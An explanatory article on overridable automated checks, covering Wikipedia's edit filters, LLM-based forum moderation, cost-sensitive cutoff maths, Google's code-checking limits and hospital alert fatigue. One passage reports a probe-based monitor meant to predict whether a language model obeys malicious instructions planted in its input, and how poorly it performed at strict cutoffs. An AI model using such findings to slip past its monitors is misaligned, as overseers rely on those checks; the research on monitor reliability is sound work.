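# Automated rule enforcement that users may override

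## What an overridable check is and how one works

An overridable check is an automated check that warns a person when an action they are about to take seems to break a rule, but lets them go ahead anyway. The warning is called a flag, and going ahead despite it is called an override. For example, hospital prescribing software warns a doctor that two drugs interact but often still accepts the order. The alternative is a hard block, which the user cannot get past alone. Designers tend to choose an overridable check when the detector catches real violations but makes too many mistakes to be relied on alone, and when a human can review the disputed cases later.

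English Wikipedia introduced a well-documented example in March 2009. AbuseFilter, an extension to the site's software, let trusted volunteers write filters, which are patterns checked against each edit before it is saved. One filter detected new or unregistered users emptying a whole page. When such a user pressed "Save page", the software displayed a message instead of saving the edit. The message stated that an automated filter had identified the edit as "potentially unconstructive" and asked the user not to replace pages with blank content because this confuses readers. Pressing "Save page" again saved the blank page. The Signpost's *Abuse Filter is enabled* (2009), a report in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper by an editor who signs as Aude, states that the filter warned 1,926 users in its first five days. Of these, 1,391 (72.2%) did not save, 464 (24.1%) saved the blank page anyway,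 and another 71 (3.7%) did so repeatedly despite several warnings.

All 1,926 had already pressed the button once, so the 1,391 who stopped would not have dropped the idea unprompted. That makes the count fairly good evidence that the message prevented blankings, though some of those users may have come back later or found another way to make trouble. The count is not evidence about whether the blankings were justified. In the comments under Aude's report, one reader demanded to know why ordinary users could blank pages at all. Another editor answered that a proposal to forbid it already existed, but that a few percent of blanked pages deserve deletion because they attack someone or contain only vandalism, and newcomers don't know how to request deletion properly. A third commenter mentioned people who find a libellous article about themselves, work out what "edit this page" means, and blank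 the page because they don't know what else to do. Some of the 464 were probably people like that, and some of the 1,391 probably were too and gave up on a reasonable edit because of the warning.

### The parts

Any overridable check has the same six parts as the blanking filter. The rule is what people write for other people to follow, in this case roughly that editors should not remove content without a good reason. The detector is whatever the software can test in place of the rule, here whether the page is now empty. The flag is the message to the user, and the choice is what the user does next (save, stop, or change the edit). The record is the software's log of the match. The reviewer makes the final decision and may undo the edit. On Wikipedia, any experienced volunteer who looks through recent edits can be the reviewer.

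Much of the difficulty comes from the gap between what a rule forbids and what its detector matches. The blanking filter is rarely wrong about whether a page is empty, but it can be wrong about whether the user had a good reason to empty it, which no pattern in the text can settle. *You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020), the first close study of these filters, examines another, called "Shouting". It matches when a new or unregistered user edits an article and adds more than 12 characters, all of them capitals, digits or punctuation, with at least five capitals in a row, unless the user also removed text of the same sort. In the paper's example, someone adds twenty random capitals and digits to the top of the article on sea otters and gets a warning, with links to help and a way to report a mistake. That case is easy to judge, but a newcomer who adds a line consisting only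 of "USS ENTERPRISE (CVN-65)" meets the same conditions.

Detectors can also break. In the first days of AbuseFilter, administrators' errors produced a filter that matched every edit on the site. Before anyone disabled it, it removed "autoconfirmed" status from 200 users. Accounts normally gain this status automatically, and it unlocks some editing rights. The extension had a mass-revert feature, and the users got their status back. If the filter had only warned people, each edit would have needed one extra click.

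### From logging to blocking

Filter managers, the volunteers who maintain the filters, choose what happens after a match. The mildest setting only writes a log entry, which the user doesn't notice. Every new filter is supposed to start with this setting so that its managers can see from the log whether the problem is common enough to deserve a filter. The next setting tags the edit to help reviewers find it. Neither setting alerts the user, so neither is an overridable check in the full sense. The "warn" setting is one, because it holds the edit back once and lets the user revise it or submit it again. A separate setting, "throttle", makes a filter respond only above a certain rate, such as a given number of edits to one page within a given number of seconds. This suits actions that are harmless once but a nuisance when repeated many times.

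"Disallow" is a hard block that stops the edit from being saved, but the error message lets the user appeal by reporting a false positive, meaning a flag on an edit that breaks no rule. Wikipedia's guidelines reserve this setting for edits that practically all well-meaning editors would reject and for cases on which the community has specifically agreed. A harsher setting, last triggered in 2012, delays a user's automatic promotion to new rights by three to seven days. The software can also block accounts and whole ranges of internet addresses, or remove users from privileged groups. According to Vaseva and Müller-Birn, English Wikipedia has never used those powers. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Enable Abuse Filter on English Wikipedia*, the original request to the developers, left them off the list of available actions. One commenter still complained that the extension's developer accepted a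 false positive rate that nobody would tolerate in a bot with the same power.

The managers move filters up and down this scale. During a wave of vandalism they may set one to warn or disallow, then relax it when few edits match. They also treat vandals and beginners differently. In January 2019 the site had 201 active filters, and the managers kept the patterns of 91 of them secret because a determined vandal could read a public pattern and work around it. Secret filters most often disallowed the edit. Public filters, many of them aimed at beginners' mistakes, most often tagged it, sometimes with a warning that suggested what to do instead. This division seems right, because a warning helps someone who would follow the rule if they knew it but does little to stop a vandal, who can press a second button and continue. The volunteers also came to say "edit filter" in everything users see, because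 a well-meaning editor who trips an "abuse filter" by accident may take offence and leave.

A warning that asks for a reason is stricter than a plain warning but less strict than a block. Wikipedia's Reference Check, a newer tool, prompts people who add text without a source to cite one. People who decline see the question "Why are you not adding a citation?" and choose from four answers. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Prompt people to contextualize why they are declining to reference new content* describes the developers' plan to attach the answer to the edit as a public tag, so that a reviewer could decide whether to undo the edit or write to its author. An experienced editor who commented on the plan expected the edit to be more informative than its author's explanation in most cases. For doubtful edits, this editor wanted the author to answer "How do you know the information you are adding?"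 instead.

Reviewers have since lost that record. Once the software could show several checks during one edit, a refusal tag no longer showed which passage it concerned, so the developers removed the tags. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Enable volunteers to identify edits in which someone declined to act*, a request to restore this information for reviewers, was still open in March 2026. In May 2026, Wikimedia's *AddReferenceEditCheck.js*, the program file behind the dialog, still prompted users for one of the four reasons and logged the choice as usage data, but reviewers could not see it next to the edit.

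### Soft enforcement with a language model

Wikipedia's filters match characters, so they can enforce only rules whose violations contain recognizable character patterns. They cannot enforce a rule such as "do not insult other members", because an insult need not contain any particular pattern. One proposal for internet forums, which its author calls "soft enforcement", uses a large language model to detect violations instead. When a user submits a comment, the forum sends the model the comment, the forum's rules and the earlier comments in the thread. The model lists any violations it finds, and the forum shows the list to the user and stores a copy in a database. The user can change the comment or leave it alone, and the forum publishes it either way.

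A moderator who decides that a published comment broke a rule can check the database to see whether its author was warned and what the warning said. Most people who comment on forums don't know the rules, and this record lets the moderator treat ignorance more gently than defiance. Under the proposal, the system could also ask the user for a short appeal before the comment goes up, and overworked moderators could read the flagged comments first. The moderator judges the comment before counting an ignored warning against its author. Otherwise, users would be in trouble for disagreeing with a model that is sometimes wrong.

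The proposal's ideas about payment have this problem. Its author estimated that GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, would probably cost a few pennies per commenter per month, and suggested charging commenters for it, with a price that rises exponentially for people whose comments the model often flags. This would penalize people for a flag before any human had looked at it, and a user with an unusual but harmless way of writing would pay more and more for the model's errors.

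A tool similar to the proposal is now in use. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run forums on the Discourse software, one owner describes a tool built on GPT-5.5 that scans new members' topics for signs of AI writing, flags suspect ones, and adds a polite explanation that cites the guidelines. The owner's small team had been spending too much time on such posts, and some members had argued when a human moderated them.

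### A mistaken flag and an optional rule

Permission to override can mean that the flag may be mistaken, so users should use their judgement. The rule still applies, and someone who overrides a correct flag has broken it. Permission can also mean that users may break the rule, in which case a user who goes ahead has done nothing wrong and the reviewer has nothing to decide. The button looks the same in both cases, so the wording has to make clear which is meant.

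Some warnings let users override a check without seeming to permit the behaviour it targets. One example is OpenGL Wiki's *MediaWiki:Abusefilter-warning-repeated-characters*, which the site, a wiki for graphics programmers, copied from Wikipedia. It explains that repeated characters are often a sign of vandalism, tells users to save the edit if it is constructive, and warns that they may lose their right to edit if it is clearly vandalism. The site's warning about large deletions, *MediaWiki:Abusefilter-warning-removal*, also distinguishes two ways a flag can be wrong. It tells users who removed a lot of text for a valid reason to save the edit and describe it, and users who did not remove much text to report an error in the filter.

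On ArchWiki, the wiki of the Arch Linux operating system, the message *MediaWiki:Abusefilter-warning* begins, "This action has been automatically identified as harmful." It then warns of reverts and blocks for unconstructive edits, and adds that a user who believes the action to be constructive "may submit it again to confirm it". The first sentence doesn't suggest that the filter could be wrong, and the message doesn't make clear what the second submission confirms. A user in a hurry could easily conclude that the action is harmful but allowed. A clearer version would be something like: "This edit may break our rule against removing content. The filter is sometimes wrong. If your edit follows the rule, submit it again. A moderator will undo edits that break the rule."

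Reference Check's list of four answers has a similar flaw. One answer is that citations are not relevant to the change, which the developers intended as a way to report that the prompt had appeared in error. Another is "I'm not sure what citation to add". A user who picks it more or less concedes that the text needs a citation, but can still publish. A newcomer might reasonably conclude that sources are optional, though Wikipedia is itself ambiguous about this. One of its founding principles is that it has no firm rules, and the project's lead wrote in Wikimedia Phabricator that the tool should embody that principle.

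A system can also let users spend points to break a rule. *LLMs for online discussion moderation*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a model that rejects comments below a site's standards and "override points" that let users post them anyway. Users might receive points weekly, earn them through reputation, or buy them. Spending a point publishes the comment whether or not the model was right, so someone with a sound objection uses as many points as someone who just wants to be rude. In a variant, the user bets points that the model is wrong. The comment goes up, a human moderator independently judges it, and the user gets the points back if the moderator sides with them. This variant lets users dispute the model's decision without exempting anyone from the rule.

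### Words for the mistakes

A false negative is an action that breaks the rule but is not flagged. For example, a filter that checks for empty pages would probably not flag a vandal who deletes everything on a page except one full stop. In systems like soft enforcement, users may also take the absence of a flag as a sign that their action is acceptable, and say so when a moderator objects.

Two measures describe how common false positives are, and people often confuse them. The false positive rate is the share of rule-abiding actions that the system flags. An honest editor can use it to estimate how often the filter will get in the way. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so it is the chance that a warning already on the screen is right. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that break the rule. Where violations are rare, most of a detector's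 flags can be wrong even if its false positive rate is low.

The override rate, the share of flags that users override, is much easier to collect, since the software can count it without a reviewer. But it doesn't show whether the flags were correct. About 28% of the users whom the blanking filter warned in 2009 went ahead. The filter had poor precision if most of them were removing libel, but if most were vandals, the precision was fine and the warning was too weak. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* comes close to treating disagreement with the prompt as an error by the check when it gives, as a "false positive rate", the 6.6% of contributors who declined to add a citation because they thought the new text did not need one. Some of them were presumably wrong about what needs a source.

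## How sensitive the detector should be

Most detectors give each action a score, and the designers choose the cutoff above which a user sees a flag. A lower cutoff catches more violations but produces more false positives. The best cutoff for a hard block depends on how common violations are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If users can override the check, the best cutoff also depends on which users obey the flag.

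### A worked example

Suppose users take 10,000 actions, of which 100 (1%) break the rule. The detector flags 90% of the violations and 5% of the 9,900 innocent actions. It produces 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so its precision is 90/585, or 15.4%. A user who sees a flag has probably done nothing wrong, even though the false positive rate is only 5%.

The low base rate causes this. The same detector would have a precision of 67% if 10% of actions broke the rule, and below 2% if only 0.1% did. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of tools that sort warnings about computer intrusions, credits the researcher Axelsson with formalizing the problem. Two decades later, according to the survey, the problem is still a main reason security analysts stop paying attention to alerts.

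A hard block with this detector stops 90 violations and 495 innocent actions. If users can override the check, and 70% of violators and 20% of innocent users comply, it stops 63 violations and 99 innocent actions. These compliance rates are invented. Wikipedia's 2009 count can't be used to estimate real ones because it doesn't separate vandals from well-meaning users. But innocent users plausibly override more often, since they usually know something about their action that the detector doesn't.

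The hard block stops 27 more violations than the overridable check, but also 396 more innocent actions. It is therefore the better choice only if a missed violation does more than 396/27, or about 14.7, times as much harm as a wrongly stopped action. A fatal drug combination is far above that ratio, but a blanked wiki page probably falls well below it because anyone can restore the page in seconds.

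If violators' compliance falls to 30%, the overridable check stops only 27 violations but still stops 99 innocent actions. The hard block then becomes the better choice at a cost ratio of about 6.3. Compliance might fall this far if violators learn that they face no consequences for pressing the button again.

### When a flag is worth showing

The same reasoning gives a rule for individual actions. Let p be the probability that an action breaks the rule, L the harm from a violation that goes through, and K the harm from stopping an innocent action. Let h be the burden of showing any flag, including the reading time and attention it uses up. Let c_v and c_i be the shares of violators and innocent users who comply.

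Without a flag, the expected cost is pL. With a flag, someone always pays h, violators go ahead anyway with probability 1 − c_v, and innocent users give up with probability c_i. The expected cost is then:

h + p(1 − c_v)L + (1 − p)c_i K

The flag is worth showing if this is less than pL, which simplifies to h + (1 − p)c_i K < p c_v L. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = (c_i K + h) / (c_v L + c_i K)

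With L = 10, K = 1, h = 0.1, c_v = 0.7 and c_i = 0.2, p* is 0.3/7.2, or about 4%. Under a hard block everyone complies, so c_v and c_i are both 1. If h is also 0, the formula reduces to K/(L + K), which is 1/11 or about 9%. This is the standard formula from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to security alerts. Elkan points out that refusing a large card payment can be rational even when the payment is most likely legitimate.

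With these numbers, an overridable check should flag some doubtful actions that a hard block should let through, because innocent users override more often than violators do. If both groups complied equally and flagging itself had no drawbacks, the compliance shares would cancel out and the threshold would again be 9%, whether 90% or 10% of people complied.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) studies how to advise people who follow only some of the advice. In its model, a decision maker follows an algorithm's recommendation with some fixed probability and otherwise does what they did before. Advice that would be best if people always followed it can then lead to much worse results than either always following it or keeping the old practice, even if people rarely deviate. The basic model has a single compliance level, though an extension lets it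 differ between situations. Choosing a threshold for flags requires at least two levels, because the argument for a low threshold depends on the difference between them.

A larger h reverses the result. At h = 0.5, p* rises to 9.7%, which is above the hard block's 9%. The two thresholds are equal when h is about 0.45, meaning that showing a flag is nearly half as bad as stopping an innocent action. This comparison doesn't add h to the hard block, which is fair if K already includes the time an innocent user spends on the error message and the violator's time doesn't matter. Lower compliance among violators has a similar effect. With h back at 0.1 and c_v at 0.3, p* is 9.4%. Under this formula, designers should show fewer flags when violators ignore them more often, though they may be tempted to show more.

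### Finding the best cutoff

The 4% threshold applies to the least suspicious action that is still worth flagging. It isn't a target for precision, which averages over all flags, including those on obvious violations. A detector can have a precision of 15.4% and still be too sensitive if the flags nearest its cutoff are almost all false.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to tell signals from noise, offers a way to check this. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) sets out the standard version. The scores of innocent actions form one bell curve, and the scores of violations form another further to the right. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ and measures how well the detector separates the groups. The cutoff is chosen separately, and its best position depends on how much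 more likely a score at that point is to come from a violation than from an innocent action.

On these assumptions, the detector in the worked example has a d′ of about 2.9. A violation is 1.7 times as likely as an innocent action to score exactly at the cutoff. Since there are 99 innocent actions for every violation, the chance that an action with that score is a violation is about 1.7%. That is below both thresholds, so the detector is too sensitive for either system. The table shows the results when each system uses its own best cutoff, with the costs used above and rounded figures.

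| System | Cutoff | Violations that go through | Innocent actions stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | none | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Hard block | original | 10 | 495 | 595 |
| Overridable check | original | 37 | 99 | 528 |
| Overridable check, 30% of violators comply | original | 73 | 99 | 888 |
| Hard block | 9% | 25 | 122 | 370 |
| Overridable check | 4% | 42 | 49 | 500 |

At the original cutoff, the overridable check has a lower loss than the hard block only if h is below about 0.22. When each system uses its best cutoff, the hard block has a much lower loss. Its designers can remove most false positives by raising the cutoff, but the overridable check lets through 30% of the violations it flags, whatever the cutoff.

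In this example, the case for letting users override the check depends heavily on later review. At the 4% cutoff, the overridable check flags 83 violations, and violators override 25 of those flags. If reviewers undo at least 13 of those overrides before they cause harm, the overridable check is again the better option, not counting the reviewers' time.

Assuming that scores follow bell curves probably makes the hard block look better than it is, because few innocent actions then have very high scores. In practice, the detector can't distinguish some innocent actions, such as blanking a libellous page, from violations, so no cutoff will separate them.

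### Scores, base rates and repeated checks

The threshold formula needs a real probability, and a detector's score may not be one. Developers often train detectors on data in which about half the examples are violations, because violations are otherwise too rare to learn from. Elkan derives the correction for a change in base rate. For example, a detector trained this way might give an action a 90% chance of being a violation. If 1% of actions break the rule where the detector is used, the true chance is about 8%. In the worked example, an 8% chance would justify a flag that users can override, but not a hard block.

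Some detectors rank actions well even though their probabilities are far too extreme. For these detectors, Elkan recommends finding the cutoff by experiment. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), a paper on systems that warn companies when a business process is heading for a bad outcome, tries different cutoffs on past cases and chooses the one with the lowest total cost. The cases must not have been used in training, and for rule enforcement, someone must already have judged whether each past action broke the rule.

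One cutoff may not suit every action either. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank loses $20 through customer annoyance when it refuses a legitimate card payment, and gains $20 when it refuses a fraudulent one, because doing so may prevent further fraud. If the bank approves a payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A wiki could likewise use a lower cutoff for edits to a living person's biography than for edits to an article about a moth.

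False positives also add up over repeated checks. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false positive rate per check gives an innocent task a 40.1% chance of at least one false flag over ten independent checks, and a 64.2% chance over twenty. Keeping that chance at 5% over ten checks would require a false positive rate of about 0.5% per check. Checks on one person's work are rarely independent, so the actual chance is usually lower, but even a small rate per action can mean that most users regularly see false flags. The same problem arises when several detectors examine the same thing. *Send Probabilities, Not Answers* (2026), which combines AI systems viewing one scene through different cameras, therefore fits a separate cutoff for each number of cameras.

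Gao also shows why a detector's overall score is a poor guide to how it will do at a strict cutoff. One detector used a language model's internal activity to predict whether the model would obey malicious instructions planted in its input. Given one unsafe attempt and one safe attempt, it ranked the unsafe one higher about 92% of the time. But at a cutoff meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Other detectors in the same test, set for 10% false alarms, had actual rates of 18.7% and 20%. Thirty-eight cases is a small sample, but the gap is large enough to matter. Gao calculates that designers need at least 59 independent innocent cases to be 95% confident that any cutoff keeps false alarms to 5%, and this holds only if new cases resemble the old ones.

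### The detector and the human as a pair

The analysis so far represents the human only as a compliance rate, but people also examine the flagged action and judge it for themselves. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement for automated factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms. An automatic monitor raises an alarm when its readings exceed a cutoff. A human operator then examines the data, confirms or rejects the alarm, and acts. Sorkin and Woods model both as noisy detectors whose information partly overlaps.

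Designers usually choose the cutoff that gives the monitor the best balance of detections and false alarms when it works alone. Sorkin and Woods show that this cutoff doesn't give the best performance for the monitor and operator together, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload can greatly improve their joint performance.

The best cutoff for the detector depends on how many flags the human reviewer has time to check, even when the detector is equally good at telling violations from innocent actions. In the worked example, suppose the reviewer judges every flag correctly but has time for only 200. The original cutoff produces 585 flags, and a random 200 of them contain about 31 violations. The stricter cutoff that was best for the hard block produces 197 flags, so the reviewer can check them all and finds 75 violations. A reviewer with unlimited time would do better with the original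 cutoff and find 90.

Real reviewers also reject some correct flags. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a detector that catches 98.4% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 14.3%, followed by an analyst who recognizes 90% of the real attacks among the alerts. When the analyst has time for only 12% of the alerts, the pair catches 97.1% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 12.6%. When the analyst reviews every alert, the false alarm rate falls to 0.7%, but detection falls to 88.5%. These figures depend on the model's assumed accuracies, but some loss of detection is unavoidable wherever an imperfect human can veto every alert. Designers therefore have a reason to make the detector more sensitive than they would if it worked alone, provided the human can keep up.

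How much a pair can gain also depends on how good each member is. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a human and a detector who each have a d′ of 1, and who use independent information, can reach about 1.3 together. A detector with a d′ of 0.5 raises the same human only to about 1.08. If the detector has a d′ of 2, the human raises the result only to about 2.06. For the best case they give the approximation

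d′ of the pair = √(d′_H² + d′_A² − 0.3 d′_H d′_A)

where H is the human and A is the automatic detector. These gains require the human to give the flag exactly the right weight. Someone who trusts a poor detector too much can do worse than they would alone, and someone who trusts an excellent detector too little drags it down. The gains also shrink when both work from the same information, as a moderator and a language model do when they read the same comment.

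Researchers disagree about how many false alarms a person working with an alarm can tolerate. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite Sorkin and Woods as showing that a human with an alarm can outperform a human alone only when the false alarm rate is relatively low. Their own experiments suggest that an alarm with more false alarms and fewer misses can be more helpful. Student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course, helped by an alarm that was right in 75% of cases. The alarm made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in the first experiment, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the second. Pilots complied less with the second alarm, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the joystick task.

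This is decent evidence that misses can do more harm than false alarms when people rely on silence to mean that all is well. It is weak evidence for tolerating a precision of 15.4%. More than half of the aircraft in the experiment were on a collision course, so even the second alarm was right 72% of the time it sounded.

Models of this kind also simplify users' goals and responses. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the human wants the same outcome as the system's designers, which is reasonable for a pilot, a doctor or a reviewer, but not for a vandal deciding whether to press "Save page" again. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, found that signal detection theory only partly explains how air traffic controllers respond to safety alerts. Controllers sometimes act without waiting for an alert, and sometimes wait for more information after seeing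 one. In a log of only their immediate responses, some of those delays would appear as overrides.

### Limits for code-checking tools

Google's Tricorder runs automatic checks on proposed code changes and posts the results as comments for the author and a human reviewer. The author can ignore a comment, so most of these checks are overridable. The 2015 paper *Tricorder*, by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, describes limits on false positives that depend on what a flag does. Hard blocks, which stop the code from compiling, must have essentially no false positives. Comments in code review must have a false positive rate below 10%. Google tolerates a higher rate in nightly reports that a dedicated cleanup team reviews.

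These percentages are shares of flags, so the 10% limit requires a precision of at least 90%. By the same measure, 84.6% of the flags in the worked example are false. Google's limit is far stricter than a 4% threshold, even though the limit is an average and the threshold applies to the most doubtful flag. Google's situation differs from the example because most of its code runs on its own servers, so it can easily fix a bug after release, while every comment interrupts a developer. Even so, with the compliance rates used above, a threshold near 90% would make sense only if one flag did more than half as much harm as the bug it warned about, and reading a comment hardly does that much. The limit makes more sense if each bad flag also makes developers less likely to read the next one, as happened at Google with an earlier tool, FindBugs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*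 (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that false positives made developers lose confidence in it.

According to a footnote in the 2018 article, its first author originally chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but the limit seems to satisfy developers and matches the cutoffs at other companies.

Google counts any report that the developer chooses not to act on as an "effective false positive". This includes correct warnings that the developer doesn't understand or doesn't think worth fixing, but not mistaken warnings that lead the developer to make the code more readable. During one week in 2009, Google engineers reviewed 3,954 FindBugs warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%. Under this definition, the other 84% were effective false positives, though many described real bugs.

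This definition makes the effective false positive rate almost the same as the override rate. That makes sense for code quality, because developers generally want their code to work and can judge whether a fix is worth the trouble, but it doesn't make sense for rules that some users want to break.

Tricorder uses a narrower measure, the "not-useful rate", which is the number of clicks on "Not useful" divided by all clicks on "Not useful", "Please fix" and "Apply fix". A check goes on probation when its rate reaches 10%. Above 25% the team may switch the check off, though in practice the team usually works with its author to fix it. The overall rate in 2014 was around 5%. The rate excludes developers who ignore a comment without clicking, although the definition was written to cover them. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the clicks as a measure of annoyance. Before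 launching a check, Google estimates its precision by running it on existing code and having people examine a sample of the results.

Counting ignored warnings as errors usefully makes whoever writes a check responsible for its wording. The static analysis chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* describes a check that flagged calls passing too many arguments to a text-formatting function. The function accepted only the placeholder "%s", but developers who had used other placeholders saw that they had as many placeholders as arguments, and reported the check as wrong nearly every week. The check was right, so a stricter cutoff would only have hidden real mistakes. Google's team rewrote the message to state that the function accepts only "%s", and the complaints stopped.

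## What repeated false alarms do to attention

In the threshold formula, the share of users who comply with a flag stays the same however many flags they have already seen. But Google's experience with FindBugs suggests that bad flags also lower compliance with later flags. Hospitals have collected a lot of data on this effect because their prescribing software shows doctors many flags, called alerts, and logs how the doctors respond.

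### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. People often blame such rates on alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to flags as they see more of them. But a doctor may also read a drug-interaction alert carefully and override it because the patient has taken the two drugs together for years.

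In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors compared a sample of overrides with patients' charts and published guidelines. They judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For alerts about drug interactions, two studies of intensive care units judged 0% and 82% of overrides appropriate. This gap probably reflects how the researchers chose and judged the overrides as well as how the doctors behaved. The reviewers also had to accept some explanations without verification. "Will monitor" was one of the most common reasons for an override, but Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed that the doctors had monitored the patient.

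Inappropriate overrides are associated with more harm. In one intensive care study, researchers counted 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two Saudi hospitals where doctors overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate. Their sample overrepresents rare types of alert, and weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the figure to about 87%. Nearly 80% of all alerts warned that the patient was already getting the same drug. A doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make a nine-milligram dose of warfarin could set off several of these.

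The pharmacists also found that the software had followed its own rules in displaying 80% of the alerts, even though the doctors were usually right to override them. For example, two strengths of warfarin are the same drug prescribed twice, but the doctor intends the patient to have both.

There were still signs of inattention. Doctors gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and 68% of the 13,461 explanations they typed were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". They overrode 91% of drug-allergy alerts, although the pharmacists judged only 62% of the drug-allergy overrides they sampled to be appropriate. Even when most overrides are appropriate, doctors can be overriding most of the alerts they should obey. By a rough calculation, out of every 100 alerts, doctors accepted about 5 and overrode 95, about 12 of them by mistake. Even if all 5 acceptances were correct, doctors obeyed fewer than a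 third of the alerts they should have. This estimate depends heavily on the 37 duplicate-drug alerts in the sample, so it could easily be well off.

*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) examines 18 months of records from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. The department's software displays alerts as a line of text inside the order form, so doctors can keep working without dismissing them. Doctors overrode 65,616 of 102,887 alerts, or 63.8%. Residents, who are still in training, overrode 64.2%, the more senior fellows 61.1%, and faculty members 55.9%. One would expect the opposite pattern if experienced doctors overrode alerts because they already knew what the alerts would tell them.

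The residents also saw far more alerts, about 260 each compared with about 17 for each faculty member. That fits the idea that exposure wears people down, but the differences by patient fit it less well. The most severely ill patients set off about 1.4 alerts per visit and the least ill about 0.6, yet doctors overrode 57.1% of alerts for the most severely ill and 68.6% for the least ill. Doctors may take more care when more is at stake, or alerts about very sick patients may be right more often. Yoo and colleagues did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

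### Three explanations

At least three different things could produce a high override rate, and they call for different remedies.

Overload is one possible explanation for why people start to ignore flags. People have limited time and attention, so they stop reading flags properly when too many arrive. If overload is the cause, people should miss correct flags that they would have obeyed on a quieter day, even when most flags are correct. Removing any flags, whether correct or false, would then help, and so would reducing people's other work.

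Another possible explanation is learned distrust, usually called the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop believing the system after enough false alarms. If this is right, the share of flags that are correct should matter more than the number of flags, and the effect should build up with experience and persist even when people have plenty of time.

People may also be responding reasonably to the odds. If only 5% of flags are right and obeying one takes effort, ignoring them can be the best policy rather than a failure of attention. Someone who reasons this way should start obeying flags once precision or the stakes pass some threshold, and should look into a flag before deciding when that is easy to do. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described something similar. Staff didn't rely on the hospital's alerts because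 they weren't effective, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

Researchers can rarely tell from hospital records whether doctors ignore alerts because of overload or distrust, because a more sensitive detector produces more alerts and a larger share of them are false. A doctor who gets fifty poor alerts a day may well be both overloaded and distrustful, and may also be right to ignore most of them.

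### Number, repetition and workload

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to try to separate the effects of workload and repetition. The clinicians had received about 1.3 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or order a test, and 326,203 drug alerts. The chance that a clinician accepted any given reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference.

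Ancker and colleagues interpret this as support for a form of overload in which uninformative alerts and complicated patients make it hard to pick out what matters. I would put less weight on the number of alerts than that suggests, because clinicians accepted almost twice as many reminders for each additional drug alert they received per visit.

The difference may come from something the records don't capture, such as patients who take many drugs. But if the number of interruptions alone made them harmful, the effect should have gone the other way. The finding about repeats fits all three explanations, since a repeated reminder takes time, leads clinicians to see reminders as useless, and is in fact less likely to be worth acting on.

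The study also tested whether people respond less to an alert simply because they have seen it before, whether or not it is right. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders. It was a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and many who came late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule the effect out. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

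A trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, which Ancker and colleagues also cite, provides better evidence that the number of messages matters by itself. Each additional message per week was associated with 41% lower odds that recipients could recall a message's content. These messages were not false alarms, so distrust is an unlikely cause. However, the lower recall doesn't show that recipients were less likely to do what the messages said.

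Interviews with intensive care nurses in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) also point to limited capacity. One nurse said about working with a fever, "I just do not have the energy to deal with alarms." A fever doesn't change how often the alarms are right, so learned distrust can't explain this reaction.

### The cry-wolf experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can set an alarm's precision and keep everything else the same. The psychologist Breznitz reported an early series of such experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Volunteers received three warnings of a possible electric shock over three minutes and could act to protect themselves at any point before it was due. Breznitz studied their fear and protective behaviour while varying the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and the time available to act. One experiment tested whether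 explaining the causes of false alarms restored the warnings' credibility.

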